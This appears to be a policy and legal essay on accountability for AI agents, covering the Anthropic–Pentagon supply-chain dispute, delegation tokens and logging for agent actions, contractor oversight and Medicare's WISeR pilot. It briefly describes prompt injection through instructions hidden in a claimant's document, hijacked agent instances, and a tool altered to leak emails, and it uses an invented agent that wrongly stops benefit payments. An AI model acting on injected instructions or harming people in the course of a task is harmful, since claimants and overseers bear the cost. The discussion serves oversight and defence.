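In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the Pentagon, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Such a term lets the customer do anything legal, even if the supplier would otherwise ban it. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's new title for the Secretary of Defense),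 ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" wording.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, objected to the bans on practical grounds. He said Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a December meeting to call the company in real time if they needed an exception, which he later described as a demand for an "approval role" in operational decisions. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. But a commander could reasonably object to having to phone a supplier in the middle of an operation.

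The other complaint concerned a particular operation. Press reports linked Claude, supplied through Palantir, to the American raid in Venezuela in January 2026, and said that someone at Anthropic had asked Palantir about it. The court's account of the incident names neither Palantir nor Venezuela. It refers to an unnamed Anthropic executive who made a comment to a software vendor, and the accounts of that comment differ:

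- Michael said that the executive had questioned whether the use of Claude was proper.
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said publicly that the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations".
- Judge Lin found nothing in the Pentagon's record to show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law, morality or something else. Nobody disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted against the company, that Anthropic had no objection to the use.
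- The judges of the federal appeals court in Washington, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), apparently referring to the same incident, described a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas operation. They said it left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

These accounts are less contradictory than they look, because a person can ask about a use without objecting to it. A developer that can't see its customer's prompts has few ways besides asking to check whether the customer is following its usage policy. The Pentagon treated the question as a sign of hostility. The trucking companies in Afghanistan had kept quiet about their guards because they feared a similar reaction.

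On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He said other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government shut a supplier out of sensitive systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin pointed out that the two threats together implied the company was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

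Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal determination on March 3. The following morning, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the latest draft of the contract, "I think we are very close here".

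The orders affected companies throughout the chain. State Department staff received instructions to "strip them out as a sub", meaning a subcontractor. One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competitor's model to serve a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence. Over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with questions and doubts. Anthropic estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The government later conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity.

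### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth's determination relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. Anthropic challenged the designation under Section 3252 of Title 10, which covers the Pentagon's national security systems, before Judge Lin in California. Only the D.C. Circuit can review exclusions under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers information technology across the government.

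| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 2018 Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Designation | Unlawful | Upheld, 2 to 1 |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for public criticism | No violation, because the Pentagon acted on the refusal of a contract term |
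| Due process | Violated, because Anthropic had no notice or chance to respond beforehand | Satisfied by prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision |

Judge Lin's ruling also covered the president's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity. Anthropic won on everything except its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and its claims against certain agencies, some of which had taken no part. The ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose any vendor it likes.

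Anthropic's access to Claude after deployment was central to Lin's reasoning. Michael had warned in a four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The government offered no evidence of how the company could do this, and in court it stopped defending the claim. It argued instead that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future model. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests every new model and decides when to install it, and that many other software suppliers could attempt the same thing. The only difference between Anthropic and its competitors was that the Pentagon said it no longer trusted Anthropic. She read section 3252 as a law against covert sabotage, not against a supplier openly insisting on a contract term.

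The government also argued that its ordinary purchasing powers would not address the risk Anthropic posed as a subcontractor. This is a real difficulty for a client without a contract with the developer. Lin replied that Michael's memorandum had never given that reason, and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with firms the government has excluded.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion for himself and Judge Neomi Rao. The reasons in its opening summary do not depend on a back door. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped the model from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". The only such incident Lin described was at the CDC, which was using the commercial model. The two courts' findings about access are compatible, because a company that can't reach a model after delivery still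 decides how to train it beforehand. The courts differ over whether that ordinary power, combined with a disagreement about contract terms, can make a supplier a security risk.

The D.C. Circuit's answer depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". The 2018 Act covers the risk that any person may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" or disrupt its use. Burke Kappler explained the reasoning in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), written for CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, for good or bad motives, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

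Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had been concerned with deliberate subversion by deceptive means. On the majority's reading, she warned, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. The phrase "any person" supports the majority because it is plainly broader than "an adversary", but "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, which supports the dissent. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, the legal commentator Kevin Frazier (2026) sided with the dissent, arguing that the majority had relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

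The exclusion under the 2018 Act has stayed in force. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. The Act lets an agency bar subcontracts as well as direct contracts, so a prime contractor that built its product on Claude must find another model for its Pentagon work.

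On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant a rehearing. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The government's appeal against an earlier injunction by Judge Lin was on hold, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

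### Who decides, and who then answers

The case for "any lawful use" rests on democratic control. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of a software company. Executives may lack the classified facts that justify a particular use. If every supplier wrote its own rules, a commander whose systems ran on several models would have to follow several private policies as well as the law. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. When Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, he wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

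The case for letting a supplier limit use rests on what it knows about its models. Amodei told Michael in January that Anthropic based its proposals on its understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. A use can be legal and still be beyond what a model can do reliably. This argument fits the principle, which Reed and colleagues draw on, that responsibility for a risk should fall on those who know about it and have control over it. Customers also lose little when a supplier is open about its limits, because they can buy from someone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

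The argument that a developer knows its model best supports Anthropic's ban on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare better than its ban on using it for mass surveillance. The company said that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, which a developer is well placed to judge. Its objection to mass surveillance was partly technical too, since Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But Anthropic also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That is a judgement about what the law ought to be, and a developer has no special authority on that question. A company may still decline work on moral grounds, but it can't then claim to be only reporting what its product can't do.

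Suppose Claude wrongly identifies a building as a military target and people die. Under an "any lawful use" contract, the officials who chose to use Claude for targeting should answer for that decision. They could not fairly blame the developer for a weakness it had disclosed. The developer would still be answerable for hiding a known fault or supplying a defective model, though it might argue in its defense that it had followed the government's orders.

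This works only if somebody can make the officials explain themselves. The operation may be classified, and the Pentagon's own lawyers will usually be the first to decide what is lawful. The dispute gives some reason for doubt. Section 3252 required Hegseth to tell congressional committees which less drastic measures he had considered and why they were inadequate, but he sent the committees identical notices that discussed none.

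A developer that can forbid certain uses of its model takes on some responsibility for where it sets the limits, and its share grows the more closely it supervises exceptions. If it approved a strike by telephone, it could hardly say afterwards that it had only supplied software. A written ban that nobody can monitor can let the developer avoid responsibility, because it can collect its fees and then point to the ban if the customer breaks it and people are harmed. The customer would be mainly to blame, but on a classified network the developer and the victims might never learn of the breach.

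A contract could require the developer to state in writing which uses it had tested and which it believed the model could not support. An official who wanted to go ahead with a use despite the developer's warning would have to sign for it by name, and the developer would keep the right to stop supplying new models. Investigators would then know who had received the warning and who had overruled it.

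## Tracing an action to an agent and the firm behind it

A signed warning identifies the official who accepted a risk, but it does not explain why an agent stopped a particular claimant's payment. To explain that, an investigator has to work back from the stopped payment to the agent, the firm running it and the people who gave it authority. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) separates three things this requires: authentication confirms who or what is acting, authorisation determines what it may do, and auditability lets others check later that nobody has altered the evidence.

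### What the record of one action must contain

For each of the 1,200 stopped payments in the invented case, the record has to contain the answers to five questions, and no single organisation is likely to hold them all.

| Question | What the record should contain | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | The running copy of the agent, its software version, and the version of the model that read the file | Subcontractor, and developer for the model |
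| Whose credentials did it use? | The account and key that opened the payment system | Agency |
| Who gave it authority? | Every grant of authority from the agency down to the agent, with limits and dates | Each party, for the grants it made or received |
| What was it working from? | The instructions, the claimant's documents and each tool the agent used | Prime contractor and subcontractor |
| Who could have stopped it? | The alerts, the staff on duty and everyone with the power to switch it off | Subcontractor and prime contractor |

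Tracing an action to an agent takes more than the product's name, because many copies of the agent can run at once. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose an ID for each "instance", roughly one session with one user. Two instances of the same system can behave differently if they have different instructions or if an attacker has hijacked one. The ID would link to facts such as the deployer's name and any earlier incidents, much as an aircraft's tail number leads to its maintenance history. The proposal doesn't cover the case where one firm runs a system for a second firm that modifies it and serves it to somebody else, which is left for later work.

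The model version needs its own entry. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi and Karim, 2026) explains that many systems use a router, which picks a model for each request according to cost, speed and ability. So two claim files that arrived a minute apart could have gone to different models.

Credentials can also mislead an investigator. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), agents often impersonate their users, for example by operating a web browser under a person's login. The agency's log might then show that a caseworker stopped all 1,200 payments when an agent did. The remedy is an access token (a small digital pass) that identifies both the person who delegated the authority and the agent that used it.

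An agent is not a legal person, so its actions have to be traced to a person or company that is. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "identity binding" for verifying a person's or company's identity and linking it to an agent. The paper compares this to a car's licence plate, which lets the authorities find the owner without showing the owner's name to everyone on the road.

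### How authenticated delegation works

Under authenticated delegation, an agent carries proof of who authorised it and what it may do. The proof relies on digital signatures, in which a signer uses a secret key to compute a code from a document. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key produced the code and that nobody has changed the document since.

South and colleagues build their scheme on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. The scheme uses three tokens. The first identifies the user, and the second identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits. The third is a delegation token, which the user signs. It refers to the other two and specifies what the agent may do, when the permission expires and how to cancel it.

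That scheme mainly connects one person to one agent. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, deal with longer chains. Their rule is that an agent handing on part of a task must also hand on only the authority which that part needs. If the agency and its contractors combined the two proposals, the process might run as follows:

1. An agency official logs in and signs a grant that lets the prime contractor read claim files and stop up to 100 payments a day for 90 days.
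2. The prime contractor signs a narrower grant to the subcontractor, with the same daily limit but for only one benefit programme.
3. The subcontractor registers the agent and signs a grant that covers the day's files and expires at midnight.
4. The agent presents the whole chain of grants whenever it asks the agency's system to stop a payment.
5. The system checks every signature, confirms that no grant is wider than the one before it, adds to the day's count and records the result.

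With that daily limit, the agent could have stopped at most 300 payments in three days instead of 1,200. A token cannot keep a running total, so the payment system has to. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes Bounded Agents, a system that does this kind of tracking. It stores an agent's history and budget and rejects forbidden combinations of actions.

Cancelling a grant of authority should also cancel every grant that depends on it. But when one agent serves several clients, cutting it off completely would interrupt the others. The survey describes a method, VERA, that removes one route of authority and leaves the agent running if it has another valid one.

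A valid chain of signatures shows which keys signed the grants, but someone may have stolen a key or attached a genuine ID to a different agent. An attacker can also trick a properly authorised agent, for example by hiding instructions in a document that a claimant submits.

The larger limitation is that permissions cannot ensure that a decision is right. South and colleagues recommend using ordinary software to limit the files, databases and tools an agent can reach, because plain-language instructions are too ambiguous to rely on. Such software can keep the agent out of tax records, but it cannot determine whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit, so it would have let through the first 100 wrongful stops each day.

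Contractors also have to pass evidence back up the chain, because the agency may be unable to inspect the subcontractor's work itself. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the firm in the middle check the subcontractor's work and sign a report for the client, which then monitors how well that firm monitors others. An independent body could certify the firm's methods. A signed report is hard to alter or disown, but like the attestations under the GSA clause, it does not prove that the prime contractor checked the work carefully.

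### What firms use and what remains a proposal

Most of the technology needed to trace an action to an agent within a single organisation is available. OAuth is widely used, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data, relies on it for authorisation. Companies can buy products to manage agents' identities, such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID. In September 2026 Nvidia launched its Open Agent Safety Platform (Jadhav, 2026, *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*). The platform combines controls on what a running agent can do with optional monitoring by separate hardware.

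Tracing has gaps when one company's agent passes work to another's. The leading standard for these handoffs is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google created and more than 150 organisations have adopted. Lotfi and Karim point out that an agent using A2A can identify only its immediate caller, because the protocol does not carry identity any further along the chain. Agents also describe their own skills, and the protocol does not check these descriptions. An extension to OAuth already supports signed chains of delegation, but the agent protocols leave it optional, so a firm cannot assume that its partners use it.

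Tomašev and colleagues find similar gaps. A2A has no standard place to attach a chain of signatures. MCP gives a caller full use of a tool and has no built-in way to restrict the caller to, say, reading. AP2, a protocol for agent payments, is closer to what they want because it leaves an audit trail and requires a signed mandate before an agent spends money, but it does not check whether the agent did the job properly.

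The agent IDs in the 2024 proposal, South and colleagues' delegation tokens and DeepMind's chain of narrowing permissions are designs, not established standards. The American standards agency, NIST, is still at an early stage. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, set out a possible project in February 2026 in a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper leaves the hardest matters as questions for the public, including how to tie an agent's action to a human's approval so that neither can be denied later. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In November the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments to help determine the scope. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence",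 which the page now uses in place of "AI".)

The planned result is a nonbinding practice guide with worked examples. The first phase would cover agents inside an enterprise and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. A subcontractor's agent working inside a government payment system does not fit clearly into either category.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has made slightly more progress. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a draft that explains how to apply existing standards to agents, without inventing a new protocol. Kasselman, Lombardo and their colleagues come from six companies, including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and the login provider Okta. An IETF working group has adopted the draft, and the IETF's page for it says it has since been replaced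 by a successor.

Even finished technical standards would leave a legal question open. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) observe that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose an independent registry that ties every agent to a legal person, as part of an architecture they designed. A registry would help an outsider who knows only the agent's name. In the invented case, the agency already knows the prime contractor's name and needs the evidence behind each decision.

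### Logging under the EU AI Act

European law will require some of that evidence. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, follow how the system performs after its sale, and monitor its operation. Both the provider (Article 19) and the deployer (Article 26(6)) must keep these logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. For benefits decisions, these duties start in December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules.

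Article 12 lists required log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for a benefits agent, so a provider could arguably comply with a log that shows every stopped payment but omits who delegated the authority.

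Both retention duties apply only to logs under the firm's "control". In a European version of the invented case, the logs would be on the subcontractor's servers. The prime contractor, as provider, and the agency, as deployer, could each claim not to control them. The Act does not clearly classify the subcontractor, which might therefore have no retention duty of its own. A court might well decide that a firm controls a log if its contract entitles it to a copy, but that reading would give a careless firm a reason not to ask for a right to copies.

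A client can avoid the argument by requiring the subcontractor to send a copy of each day's log to storage the client controls. This also protects the records if the subcontractor goes bankrupt or deletes them during a dispute. Six months may also be too short, since the log could be gone by the time a claimant files a late appeal. The contract should require that the records be kept until the time for appeals and lawsuits has run out.

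### Confidentiality and zero-retention contracts

A complete log of a benefits decision contains the claimant's income, address and perhaps medical history. It may also contain the prime contractor's instructions to the agent, which a competitor would want to see. Tomašev and colleagues add that a firm may not want its client to know who its supplier is, because the client might then go to the supplier directly.

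Identity systems create a privacy problem. South and colleagues warn that under OpenID Connect, the company that verifies identities can see which services an agent visits and build a profile of its user. They suggest giving each service a different pseudonym for the same user, though this makes the system more complicated.

The most direct conflict with logging comes from zero-retention contracts, in which the developer promises not to store the customer's requests or the model's answers once it has returned the answers. An agency handling medical records has good reason to want this, but if a claimant complains two months later, the developer will have no copy of the claimant's file or the model's answer.

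The parties can reduce the conflict by dividing the record. The developer keeps the time, a reference number, the model version and a hash of each request and answer. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and any change to the document produces a different string. The subcontractor or the agency keeps the documents. In a dispute, an investigator recomputes the hash from the stored document and compares it with the developer's copy. A match shows that this was the file the model received. The contract has to let the developer keep this much, because a promise to store nothing would forbid even the hash. The parties should also mix a secret random number into each hash. Otherwise, if the model's answer is just "stop" or "pay", anyone could compute both hashes and see which it was.

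Zero-knowledge proofs go further by letting a firm prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the data. Tomašev and colleagues see a use for them in sensitive work but expect them to add delay and require more computation. The proofs also would not settle the invented case, because a model can run exactly as designed and still misread a document.

### How many of the stopped payments could be traced

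Suppose an investigator can trace a stopped payment from end to end only if the agency, the prime contractor, the subcontractor and the developer have all kept matching records of it. If each keeps 95% of its records, and losses at one are independent of losses at the others, the chance that all four have the record of a given payment is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The investigator could then trace about 977 of the 1,200 payments, but not the other 223, which are worth about $200,000. If each organisation keeps only 80% of its records, the chance falls to about 41%, and the investigator could trace about 492 payments. To make 95% of payments traceable, each organisation would have to keep 98.7% of its records.

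Losses are unlikely to be independent, because firms in the same chain often share cloud services and software. The table shows how many payments the investigator could trace under different patterns of loss.

| Pattern of loss | Each keeps 95% | Each keeps 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 977 | 492 |
| All four lose the same records | 1,140 | 960 |
| No record is missing from more than one organisation | 960 | 240 |

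Shared failures therefore raise the number of complete traces, because the organisations lose records of the same payments. But they also remove the backup copies. An investigator can often reconstruct an entry missing from one organisation using the records of the other three, but not when all four have lost their records of the same 60 payments.

Losing records is worse if it happens while the agent is malfunctioning. A 3.6-hour outage would remove 5% of the subcontractor's three-day log. If the same overload that broke the log also made the agent misread documents, those hours might contain several hundred of the wrongful stops. The firm could truthfully report that it had kept 95% of its log and still be missing much of the evidence about those stops.

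The records also have to match, and software logs can conflict, as the two lists of Afghan convoy guards did. One firm may file by claimant number and another by request number, and their clocks may be a few minutes apart. The simplest solution is for the first system to create a reference number and every later system to copy it. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, has published common conventions for recording agents' actions and tool calls.

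How serious the gaps are depends on what the investigator wants to know. The 977 traces are more than enough to find a fault common to all the payments, provided the missing ones are a random sample. If nearly all of the 977 involve the same type of document, the model or its instructions are the likely cause. A claimant who wants compensation for a late fee needs the trace of one particular payment, which may be among the 223 that are missing.

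### When several suppliers' agents work on one task

So far the case has involved a single agent. Anita Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, describes systems in which a coordinating agent divides a task among specialist agents from other companies, choosing them as it works. No person picks the combination, and the client may not know which companies' agents took part.

Suppose the benefits agent sends a claimant's foreign employment contract to a document-reading agent from a second company, which sends it to a translation agent from a third. The translator renders a phrase meaning "seasonal work" as "regular work". The document reader then reports a permanent job, and the benefits agent stops the payment. Both responded reasonably to what they received, and the translator's small mistake would be harmless in most documents. An investigator who has only the final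 decision will probably blame the benefits agent. To find the translation error, the investigator needs the text passed at each handoff, which Srinivasan reports most systems do not keep.

The two extra companies also make a complete trace less likely. If six organisations each keep 95% of their records, the share of payments that can be fully traced drops from 81% to 74%, or about 882 of the 1,200. An agent using A2A can identify only its immediate caller, so the translation company might not know that its work affected a benefits claim.

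Suppliers can also change their tools without notice. Lotfi and Karim cite postmark-mcp, an email tool for agents that worked properly for fifteen releases before someone added a single line that secretly copied every outgoing message to an attacker. A log that recorded only the tool's name would not show whether an agent had used the safe version or the malicious one.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a way to limit how much the client has to trace. At set points in the chain, an agent would have to either stop and ask a person for fresh authority or accept full liability for everything further down. In practice, the firm behind the agent would have to accept that liability. The client could then claim from that firm without finding the translator, though the firm would still want the trace to recover its money.

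### Whether the law should require traceability

Srinivasan wants regulators to require logging at every handoff between agents. Each entry would record which agent acted, which company built it, what instructions it received and what output it produced. A verifiable identity standard would link each agent to its developer.

The best argument for requiring firms to keep logs is that they have a reason not to, since a log can become evidence against the firm that keeps it. A subcontractor that records every ignored alert is easier to sue than one that records nothing, and it also has to pay for storage. Tomašev and colleagues expect competition to discourage safeguards in a similar way, because agents that skip safety checks can be cheaper and faster. A client with enough bargaining power can demand logs by contract, but the claimants have no contract that would let them do the same.

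Storage is a minor cost. If the agent checked a million files, and each check produced a megabyte of text at each of four organisations, the total would be four terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Protecting the data costs more. A rule requiring every company to keep the full text would leave copies of claimants' medical and financial records with firms that had no other reason to hold them, and each copy could leak. The divided record described above avoids most of this risk.

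A more serious objection is that NIST and the IETF have not finished their work, so a law that prescribed a format now might lock in a poor one. Legislators could instead list the facts that firms must record and leave the format to the standards bodies. They would also have to decide who keeps the log. For an open-weight model, that has to be whoever runs the model.

A general mandate would also burden much harmless activity. *IDs for AI Systems* recommended only limited experiments, concentrated where AI could have a large effect, and said services should stay open to systems without IDs. Tomašev and colleagues would make verification compulsory for certain classes of task, such as financial transactions and the handling of health data. Limiting the requirement by task seems right, because an agent that stops a person's income should leave a record that an outsider can follow, but an agent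 doesn't need to do so when it books a meeting room.

Even a narrow mandate would need a penalty for missing records, because otherwise a firm that had made a serious mistake would often be better off losing the log than producing it. A court could, for example, shift the burden of proof to the firm that failed to keep the records.

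## Supervising contractors who run agents

Logs mostly help after the damage is done. To halt the benefits agent on the first morning it went wrong, someone had to be watching, recognise that it was wrongly stopping benefits, and have the power to intervene. In American government contracting, those abilities usually belong to different people.

### Who gives the orders and who sees the work

A contracting officer signs a contract for the government and can change its terms. Contracting officers often work far from the job, so they can appoint a representative, usually someone from the agency that needs the service who has technical knowledge. The representative checks the work and tells the company what to correct, but cannot change the contract's terms. The company's own managers direct its employees.

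| Person | May order | Usually sees |
|---|---|---|
| Contracting officer | Changes to the contract, withheld payments, termination | Invoices, reports and complaints |
| Contracting officer's representative | Correction of work that falls short of the contract | Whatever the contract opens to inspection |
| Contractor's managers | What their staff do each day | The work itself, including an agent's alerts |

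The people best placed to see a contractor's work answer to the contractor, and they don't always monitor it. The Army, for example, partly blamed a 2016 suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield on a contractor's poor supervision of an employee.

In the invented case, a representative who noticed the wrongful stops would have to phone the prime contractor, which would then tell the subcontractor to switch the agent off, unless the agency had secured its own right to switch it off.

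### Work the government may not contract out

A 1998 American statute defines an "inherently governmental function" as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. Commanding troops, setting an agency's policy and awarding contracts all qualify. Gathering information and giving advice normally fall outside this definition, so contractors may do both.

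Many decisions fall in between. Under 2011 guidance from the White House's procurement office, a contractor may use discretion if existing rules set the range of acceptable decisions and officials exercise meaningful oversight and give final approval where necessary.

None of this was written with software in mind, but it is most naturally read to mean that a decision by a contractor's agent is the contractor's decision. Stopping a payment because the claimant has died is close to applying a fixed rule, but stopping one because a claimant's account of a separation seems untrue takes judgement, and the agency would find it much harder to defend leaving that to the agent. In both cases, the agency's defence depends on its having meaningful oversight, which is hard to show if no official has time to read the decisions.

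Agents also make the rule harder to apply because officials classify the task before they sign the contract, and the agent chooses its steps afterwards. A job that the contract describes as collecting documents can turn into deciding which claimants to believe.

### Abu Ghraib

The Army hired interrogators for Abu Ghraib prison through a contract for computer services. By August 2003 it urgently needed people to question detainees, but the Pentagon's contracting office in Iraq was busy buying water trucks and portable toilets. The Army instead used an Interior Department office in Arizona that charged other agencies a fee to place orders for them.

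According to GAO's *Interagency Contracting* (2005), that office issued CACI 11 orders worth over $66 million in eight months. CACI already had an information technology contract with GSA, but Interior's inspector general and GSA later determined that 10 of the 11 orders fell outside that contract. CACI had chosen job titles whose rates would cover its costs and profit, such as "Senior Functional Analyst" for an interrogator and "Training Specialist" for a screener. Its employees also helped write the government's descriptions of the work, and one description in the official file was on CACI's letterhead.

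Interior's contracting officer was supposed to confirm that the Army's representatives in Iraq were trained, and to send each of them a letter listing their duties. Interior never checked the training, and it sent all but one of the letters months late or not at all. Most representatives did not know they had to verify the hours CACI billed, so they just signed the invoices. About six months after the first orders, the Army's chief of contracts in Iraq was still asking Interior what the contract number was and who was tracking the hours.

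No representative worked at the prison, and the one in Baghdad told GAO that he relied on soldiers at the prison to report to him. Major General George Fay, who investigated the abuse for the Army in 2004, found that nobody had told those soldiers how to oversee contractors. A military interrogator identified CACI's site manager as the contractors' main point of contact. Fay also described an organisation chart on which a CACI employee headed a section with soldiers under him. He concluded that the lack of oversight had contributed to the conditions in which the abuse occurred. Former prisoners later sued CACI over the abuse.

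CACI objected that the auditors had made too little allowance for the war. The auditors answered that the emergency might well have justified skipping competition, but that the agencies had never used the exceptions that allowed it. They did not accuse CACI of malfeasance. They thought officials had not done their duties and the company had stepped in.

The way the government paid for the work made the lack of supervision worse. CACI billed by the hour, which gave it no reason to be efficient. Interior's office earned fees from each order and rated its staff partly on customer satisfaction, so it had little reason to challenge its customers. A benefits agency that buys an agent through another agency's contract runs a similar risk. The officials placing the order may know nothing about benefits, and the benefits staff may not realise that supervision is their job.

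In June 2004, the Interior Department banned its contracting officers from buying interrogation services. In 2009, Congress barred contractors from interrogating military detainees but allowed the ban to be waived.

### Too few supervisors

Congress created the bipartisan Commission on Wartime Contracting in 2008 to examine contracting in Iraq and Afghanistan. Its 2011 report, *Transforming Wartime Contracting*, estimated that waste and fraud had consumed $31 billion to $60 billion of the roughly $206 billion spent on contracts and grants, or 15% to 29%. Some of that money went to projects that would have been a bad idea even with good supervision, such as ones the host country could not afford to maintain.

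In 2010 the Defense Department, the State Department and the US Agency for International Development had over 260,000 contractor employees in Iraq and Afghanistan. Across the government, the number of contract specialists had risen by only 3% between 1992 and 2009. Agencies sometimes hired contractors to manage other contractors, which the Commission on Wartime Contracting considered a sign that the government had too few staff of its own.

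The commission also thought the rule on inherently governmental functions gave officials too little guidance. Officials tended to assume they could safely contract out anything the rule did not forbid. The commission wanted them to weigh the operational, political and financial risks of each task before contracting it out, and to phase out private guards for some tasks. Weighing the risks of each task suits agents better than a list of forbidden functions, because an agent that is harmless when it sorts mail can be dangerous when it stops payments.

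Agencies buying AI are also short of people who can judge the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* examined AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. About 77% of the provisions were standard boilerplate, and only 2.4% dealt with fairness and accountability. It concluded that many agencies are poorly equipped to evaluate how the systems perform.

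### Medicare's WISeR programme

On January 1, 2026, Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, began paying technology companies to screen treatment requests. The pilot, called WISeR, runs in six states and covers more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections in the spine. Doctors must either get approval in advance (prior authorisation) or have their claim reviewed before Medicare pays it. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), six companies do these reviews, while Medicare's regular contractors keep their existing roles.

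The companies earn a share of the money that Medicare saves. A company can earn a payment when it turns down a request that fails Medicare's coverage rules, according to the *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. To set the payment, CMS starts with the average cost of the procedure in that region and adjusts it, partly for the company's accuracy and speed. Medicare's regular contractors recover the cost of their reviews whatever they decide.

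This is a worrying way to pay someone who decides whether patients get treatment. Jones Day's *CMS Launches AI Program to Screen Prior Authorization Requests for Treatments* (2025) points out that several states forbid similar arrangements in commercial health plans. CMS has tried to offset the incentive by paying a company nothing for a denial that a doctor or patient later overturns. The company also bears the cost of reviewing a request each time a doctor resubmits it, and CMS audits decisions. But the loss of payment doesn't help patients who give up without appealing.

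Software cannot deny a request alone. A licensed clinician or clinical reviewer must confirm that the request fails the coverage rules. But the companies carry out these reviews, so the person who makes the final denial works for a company that profits from it. Patients and doctors can appeal a denial through Medicare's ordinary process.

Supervision began quickly. Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork or questionable denials, as Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, reports:

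- Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some of them for 23 days. Its deadline for a first decision was three days.
- Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters at all.
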